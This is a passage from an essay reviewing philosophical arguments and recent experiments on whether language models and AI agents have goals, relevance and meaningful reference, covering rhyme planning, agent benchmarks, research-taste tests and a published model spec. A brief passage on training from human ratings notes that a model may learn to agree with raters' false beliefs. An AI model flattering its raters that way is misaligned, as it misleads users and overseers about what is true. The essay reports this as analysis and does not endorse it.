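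All three studies used models from 2023 or earlier, which are far behind those of late 2026, so their results are weak evidence of what current systems can do. They are more useful as counterexamples, because even one case like the surfboard counts against the claim that an algorithm can't find any use that nobody gave it. Critics can reply that the training text included bridges made of planks, which is probably true. A better test would use newly made objects that nobody had written about, and would score only solutions that worked when someone tried them. It should also include people, since they too draw on what they already know when they improvise.

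### Turning a situation into a problem

Jaeger and colleagues apply a similar argument to relevance. They borrow a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage between small worlds, where every problem is well defined, and large ones, where most are not. A chess program lives in a small world. A bacterium lives in a large one, where signals are faint and ambiguous and new things keep happening. Before it can solve a problem, it has to pick out what matters and so turn the situation into a problem. They call this relevance realization, and give several reasons for thinking that no algorithm can fully capture it:

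- The features that might matter in a situation don't form a definite set, so we can't specify a space to search.
- Relevant features have no property in common across all situations.
- We can't infer which features are relevant from other relevant features.
- Finding the right space to search is itself a search problem, which needs its own search space, and so on.

The last reason is Dreyfus's regress, which stops if a system can pick something out without having made an earlier selection. The other reasons show that nobody can write a universal theory of relevance, but they don't rule out an algorithm that finds what is relevant. There is no universal theory of nourishment either, because different things feed different creatures, yet a bacterium needs only simple chemical reactions to detect its own food.

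They compare relevance with evolutionary fitness. Just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment, no fact is relevant in every situation. In their account, organisms find what is relevant by continually adjusting the balance between competing strategies, such as exploring new places and exploiting familiar ones. The account is sensible, but it makes relevance look more computable, because programs also balance exploring against exploiting, and natural selection is one of the easier natural processes to imitate on a computer.

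Jaeger and colleagues reply that such programs start with goals they were given. An organism's goals, its possible actions and its affordances keep changing one another. If a crow learns to bend wire, it can use a piece of wire as a hook, and food at the bottom of a tube becomes worth going after. They argue that no algorithm can capture this process because each element partly defines the others. Rosen's followers gave the same reason, but a program can handle mutual dependence by updating each element in turn. The argument from Jaeger and colleagues therefore depends on where the goals come from.

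### Finding a use and having a stake

According to Roli and colleagues, algorithms can't find new uses for things because they can't want anything. But a system can find a use without benefiting from it, as long as it has a standard for telling whether the use works. A locksmith can find an ingenious way to open a stranger's door without caring what is behind it. Having a stake in the outcome also isn't enough to find new uses. A drought can kill an oak tree, but the tree can't improvise a tool to get water.

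The locksmith does have a life of her own, in which some things matter to her, and a critic can say that she learned what doors are for by living it. But this would have to be a claim about understanding, because we can test whether a system finds the use, and programs have passed some of the tests.

The claim about stakes is stronger on its own. Jaeger and colleagues think that motivation ultimately comes from being fragile and mortal. When a cleaning robot's battery runs down, the robot stays in one piece and someone can recharge it. We can also stop a program, copy it and start it again next year. Some bacteria can also form spores that lie dormant for years and then revive. But a growing bacterium, unlike the robot, has to keep rebuilding itself.

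This supports part of the critics' case. A program doesn't determine whether the machine running it makes its own parts, so running a program can't be enough to give a machine this kind of stake. The self-maintenance account also helps the task claim by plausibly explaining where some problems come from, since a bacterium needs food because of how it maintains itself. But needs would support the acquisition claim only if meaning required them, and the account doesn't establish that. The color robots' words might still refer to colors, even though nothing bad happens to the robots if they get a word wrong.

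The argument also doesn't show that all machines lack a stake. Jaeger and colleagues say that machines have only the purposes people impose on them. That describes existing machines well. But if a robot made its own parts and would fall apart if it stopped making them, its standards would no longer come only from its designers' reasons for building it. Roli and colleagues allow for this possibility, suggesting that engineers might build robots out of living cells.

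### Degrees of agency

Several of these writers treat agency as something that organisms have and machines lack. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think this leaves agency unexplained, and that it is also a mistake to find agency wherever something returns to a stable state, since flames and hurricanes can do that. They separate four conditions that people often confuse. A bacterium gives a rough idea of each:

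| Condition | What it requires | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerating its own constraints while taking in matter and energy | Replacing worn-out enzymes |
| Goal-directedness | Acting in ways that tend to keep it viable | Pumping out a poison |
| Agency | Changing how it deals with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen | Swimming toward richer food before it starves |
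| Open-endedness | Rebuilding what it can sense and do, and the norms it follows | A lineage evolving a way to live on nylon waste |

Systems don't all have to meet the conditions in a fixed order. The theory builds on a model by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, which revises Rosen's. *Naturalizing relevance realization* explains that systems of Hofmeyr's kind are closed to efficient causation but open to formal causation, so their parts can change form while the system goes on making them. For example, a bacterium that runs out of one sugar can start producing enzymes for another, and it still makes all its own enzymes. One of the causes in the model is the chemical environment inside the cell, which no single part produces.

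López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) had already added time to Hofmeyr's model, and the 2026 paper makes time central. A cell's constraints act, decay and get replaced at different speeds, so the cell can't be closed at a single instant. This answers part of Korbak's criticism. It also weakens the case that life is uncomputable, because López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the unfolding system as a network of probabilities that change with its history. They call their approach "computationally enactivist", meaning it combines the computationalists' interest in internal organization with the view that meaning arises in a body that maintains itself.

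They also want agency to be testable by experiment. For example, researchers can block a cell's production of an enzyme and see whether it loses the ability to make other parts, and whether it compensates. A machine could be tested in a similar way. They regard purposes that come from within as one sign among several, not a test that separates every organism from every possible machine. Passing would be hard for anything people build from nonliving parts, since, as they point out, nobody can yet build even a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

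## What language models and AI agents show, from 2020

According to the self-maintenance account, language models have no goals of their own because they don't make or repair their own parts. Yet they now do much of what critics thought a program could never do without understanding. They learned this from text that people wrote for their own purposes, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' apparent understanding and purpose is their own and how much comes from those people.

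### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding, 2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They define meaning as a relation between form, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and what a speaker intends to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out that intention from its form. Text contains only form, so in their view no amount of it can reveal what the speaker intends.

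They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

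The story supports two conclusions, that the octopus doesn't know what its messages mean and that its replies will eventually show this. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Models can now give sensible advice in such an emergency. Bender and Koller had also thought that a system that didn't understand meaning would need to memorize endless pairs of messages and replies, since people always have new things to say. Models handle new messages without memorizing such pairs. So the second conclusion, which predicted behavior, has failed, at least for the models people now use.

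This doesn't refute the claim about form, because those models learn from more than form. In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model reads all the Java programs on GitHub but never sees one run, and must then predict what a program will do. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes tests, which specify the output a program should give for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to recognize these tests might learn some meaning from them, but said it would then be learning from more than form. By the same reasoning, picture captions, people's ratings of answers and the results of running code all go beyond form, and companies train models on all of them. The argument therefore applies to few current systems. It also risks becoming untestable if any part of a text that teaches a model about meaning counts as more than form.

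Bender and Koller also cite evidence from children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same thing as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. This is good evidence that children need to interact with people to learn a language. But language models learn fluent German without such interaction, so the evidence doesn't show what other kinds of learners need.

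Bender has kept to her view. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines".

### How much of the world is in the text

Text contains a lot of information about how things in the world are related. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few color words with their codes, then asked for the codes of other color words. A code lists the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen needs to show a color, so red is 255, 0, 0. GPT-3, which had learned only from text, did well. The codes are also text, but a screen turns them into light, so anyone can see whether the model has the right color. GPT-3 resembled the learner who was told what two made-up words meant and could then work out a third. The octopus might likewise need only a few connections with the islands to find many more.

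Researchers have also compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and found that a simple mapping can connect the internal organization of the two kinds of model. Larger models matched better. But the researchers built the mapping from words and pictures that people had already paired, and Bender and Koller's argument was about a learner with no such pairs.

A matching structure isn't enough to give a model's states a meaning, because some matching structure is easy to find. Words such as "and" and "or" may be exceptions. A circuit's voltages don't determine which of the two it computes, but in text, a writer who asserts "A and B" will usually go on to accept A, while one who asserts "A or B" may not. For nearly all other words, something has to select the right match.

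### Training as a source of reference

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training can do this. Language models turn words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the problem is whether those vectors are about anything outside the text. Drawing on theories like Millikan's, they propose that a state inside a model is about something if:

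1. the state carries information about that thing, and
2. training kept the state because it carries that information.

As Sloman had argued, the information can come through other people's reports. Most of us know about enriched uranium only through such reports, and Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in the chain.

Their main example of how training preserves a state is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question, a second program learns to predict the rankings, and training adjusts the model so that its answers rank higher. Raters look for truth, among other things. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and a certain internal state makes the model answer "Canberra". If raters prefer that answer because it is true, training strengthens the state. On this account, the state now has the function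 of carrying information about Australia, and the model is wrong if it answers "Sydney", whether or not anyone notices.

If the raters in this example all wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will reward the model for agreeing. Arguably, then, the function of the model's states is to track what raters believe rather than what is true, just as a frog's state might mean either food or small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that raters are instructed to reward truth and usually recognize it. Training that uses automatic checks has less of this problem, because whether a program runs or crashes doesn't depend on what a rater thinks of it.

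Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that whether a language model's words refer to things depends on its having a body or a camera. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict how the recordings continue. The model would connect the word "apple" with the sight of apples and the movements of eating one, but it would still have been trained only to predict recordings. In their 2026 discussion of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they say that attaching a language model to a robot doesn't by itself make its words refer to anything new, unless the training depends on whether the robot's movements succeed, as it does in recent models that learn from images, language and actions together.

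A reader of that discussion, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also choose the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller because they guide successful behavior. If that is enough for meaning, a good thermostat has it too. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they claim only that some of a model's states are about things, and they say this doesn't require a mind, understanding or consciousness. Their theory therefore contradicts the interpretation claim, and also the acquisition claim as far as it is about meaning. It leaves open whether understanding requires more.

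In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) says their theory doesn't solve the problem even for meaning. He thinks grounding belongs to organisms, which encounter the world through their concerns, and that simple organisms can do this without inner representations. This is a version of the acquisition claim. Concerns would explain why a bacterium responds to sugar, but that isn't yet a reason to think a word needs them to refer to sugar.

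### The bat in the window

Other philosophers think a model's words refer to things because people's words do. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the words a model learns from already have a history of use, so the text is more than a string of shapes. We can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because our use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who had. In 2025 Steffen Koch built on this to argue that models inherit the reference of names in a similar way.

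Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would say her statement is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because that is what she intended, even though her listeners would naturally have taken it to mean a baseball bat.

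Ambiguous words are only the beginning of their argument. They point out that any mark could have meant something else, and that conventions decide what it does mean. But an intention has to determine which convention a speaker is using. A speaker of British English who says there is something in the boot means the back of a car, while a Canadian means footwear. (Speakers can't choose freely, since someone who knows that the listeners are Canadian can't expect them to think of a car.)

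Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow one kind of exception. If Sita reports overhearing that a bat is stuck in the window, but doesn't know which kind of bat, the meaning of her report depends on what the earlier speaker intended. So a word's meaning on a particular occasion can come from someone other than the person who says it. This only partly helps Mandelkern and Linzen, because a model usually writes new sentences rather than repeating a particular person's.

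The bat example shows that something has to select one meaning over another. In people, an intention does this. In a language model, the vector for "bat" changes with the words around it, so it can differ between a story about caves and one about baseball, and the difference affects what the model writes next. If the next sentence is about wings, we have a reason beyond our own reading to say that the word meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this vector isn't an intention, but they would then have to explain why only an intention can select a meaning.

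Rhee takes a middle position. He thinks reference consists of a pattern of abilities rather than a single link between a word and a thing. A model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answer questions about each and accept corrections. Rhee counts this as a derivative kind of reference, which comes from human practice and doesn't amount to understanding. This seems a fair description of what models do, though calling the reference "derivative" assumes much of the answer to whether they understand.

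Researchers have also been divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense. It also discusses Pavlick's proposal to settle the question by studying the models' internals and not by thought experiments alone. Researchers have begun to study purpose this way.

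### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model writes rhyming verse. A language model produces text one piece at a time, so it might choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it added, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

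The researchers had a method for breaking the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to occur with a particular word or idea. They found that features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. To test whether these features mattered, they changed them:

| Change at the end of the first line | How the second line ended |
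|---|---|
| None | "a starving rabbit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "a powerful habit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" and add "green" | "the garden's green" |

The whole line changed, not only its last word, so that it still led up to its ending. When the researchers substituted other words in this way, the model ended its line with the new word in about 70% of cases.

This is much better evidence of a goal than behavior alone, because the researchers changed the supposed goal and the behavior followed. It also avoids the difficulty of the missing goal-object, because a state standing for "rabbit" influenced the words before it, when the model hadn't yet written "rabbit". Rajcic and Søgaard had found no goals in the stored numbers of small networks, but Lindsey and colleagues looked at the model's activity as it worked.

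People chose the label "rabbit" for the feature, but the effect of changing the feature doesn't depend on the label. Nobody marked the word on a dial, as someone marked 20 °C on the thermostat. The experiment doesn't explain why the line should rhyme at all. The model aimed at "rabbit" because the researchers had asked for a couplet and because it had learned from human verse that couplets rhyme. A different request would have given it a different aim a moment later. But a poet who writes verses for a greeting card company also rhymes to order, so being given a goal doesn't rule out really having it. Unlike the model, the poet also has goals that the company didn't give her, such as paying the rent.

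### Trying and being able

A system can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models tasks that involved measuring, choosing and stacking simulated blocks, and tested each required skill separately. They used the results to predict how well a model would do if it fully used its skills.

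For example, suppose random choices would produce a tower 30 centimeters high, and a model with these skills should manage 50 centimeters. If it builds a 45-centimeter tower, it achieves 15 of the possible 20 centimeters of improvement, or 75%. A less skilled model could build a lower tower and still get a higher score.

Most of the models fell short of what their skills allowed, and encouraging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. Each model scored fairly consistently across tasks, which suggests that the test measures something real about the model. But "trying" here means only using one's skills for the assigned task. A bored employee would also score low, because he has other things he would rather do.

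*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behavior and the internal states of a language model that had to move through a grid to a goal square. The researchers could tell roughly where the model and the goal were from the model's internal activity. Most of the model's moves agreed with this inner map, including some that were wrong on the real grid. Such evidence can help distinguish a model that is heading for the wrong place from one that isn't heading anywhere. In both studies, the researchers chose the goal.

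ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games whose players get no instructions and have to discover how each game works and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model matched and surpassed people in how few actions it needed. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing much more exploration than people, even in games they solved. The result counts against Dreyfus's view that a program needs somebody to tell it what is relevant. It is only indirect evidence about the task claim, because the designers gave each game a hidden goal, and discovering that goal is different from deciding what is worth doing.

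### Work that clients had defined

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, on 240 real freelance projects. The projects come from fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the work a human professional delivered, which took about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

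In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The agents of 2025 must have failed at real work mostly because they lacked skill, since Fable 5.2 later did better and doesn't have needs or a life that they lacked. This makes it hard to explain the 2.5% by their having no purposes of their own, as a critic might have done.

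The project briefs also leave some requirements unstated. Someone who orders a floor plan won't think to write that the bathroom needs a door. To deliver acceptable work, an agent has to infer these requirements and break a vague request into smaller, definite problems. So in a narrow sense agents do formulate problems, which Dreyfus thought a program could not do. But the client decided that the building was worth designing, and the evaluators judge the result by what the client wanted, so even a score of 100% would be compatible with the task claim.

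### Judging which research is worth doing

A better test of the task claim would ask a model which problems are worth working on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, come closer to this. They measure whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Baig and colleagues built the test as follows:

1. They took 93 research proposals written by people and had a model, Claude Opus 4.6, work out questions that might have prompted them.
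2. After checking the questions and adding some of their own, they kept 45, and the model wrote three new proposals for each.
3. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had given the two proposals scores at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both.

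To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. The preferences and scores agreed 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Someone tossing a coin for 92 unrelated pairs would usually get between 40% and 60%, so even the best result was barely better than guessing. Some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, which makes the results even less certain. In November 2026 Sarah Wang tested newer models. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

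Some of the evidence suggests that the models lack skill. Fable 5 scored 48% when it did little reasoning and 60% when it did the most, and a system wouldn't acquire purposes by thinking for longer. Models also mistakenly changed their estimates, by up to 25 percentage points, when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

Other evidence suggests that the models applied the wrong standard. They were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on how well they did so. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on 18 such pairs by 17 percentage points. Training had made the models good at giving people what they ask for, which interfered here with judging what was worth asking. This gives some support to critics who say that models take their problems from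 others. But the models did better without the question, so they had some ability to apply another standard.

If a model scores below chance, and not just by bad luck, it must be detecting some difference that matters to the experts and consistently choosing the opposite of what they would.

Before discussion, the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time. In 23% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analyzed, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and how easy the work would be. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* doubted that either people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

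The test therefore measures how well a model predicts the preferences of a small group. A system with no purposes could score perfectly by learning what the group likes, and a researcher with strong purposes of her own might score badly because she disagrees with the group. So the low scores don't confirm the task claim, and high scores wouldn't have refuted it. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, avoided asking for opinions by having models predict how quickly papers would collect citations. The models did badly at this too, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor measure of good research.

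No model came up with its own problems unprompted in either test. Baig and colleagues had a model write the proposals, but they gave it starting questions that came mostly from human research.

### Purposes supplied in writing

Companies also tell their models in general terms what to aim for. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version organized around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, and to treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that is.

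Suppose someone asks a model to shorten a eulogy to 300 words, and the easiest cut would remove the only mention of the dead man's sister. The instruction doesn't mention her, but the family would probably want her kept in. OpenAI removed much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks that more capable models need judgment in cases that instructions don't cover. Polanyi, who had made a similar point about judges and legal codes, concluded that only a person could supply this judgment, whereas OpenAI expects a trained program to supply it. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter as well as what they are.

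The words of the Model Spec can't do this by themselves, because a model has to apply them. It can apply "serve what people value" only because it has learned from a huge amount of text what people tend to value, and because training has rewarded it for acting on that. If it keeps the sister in the eulogy, it has found a problem nobody stated. The standard that made this a problem came from OpenAI, the family and the people who wrote the text it learned from.

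Children also get their first values from other people. But they can grow up to reject what their parents taught them, and we often take this as a sign that their values have become their own. OpenAI tries to prevent the equivalent in its models by setting firm boundaries and keeping the models under human oversight. There are good safety reasons for this, but it means these models would be expected to keep serving other people's purposes even if a program could have its own.
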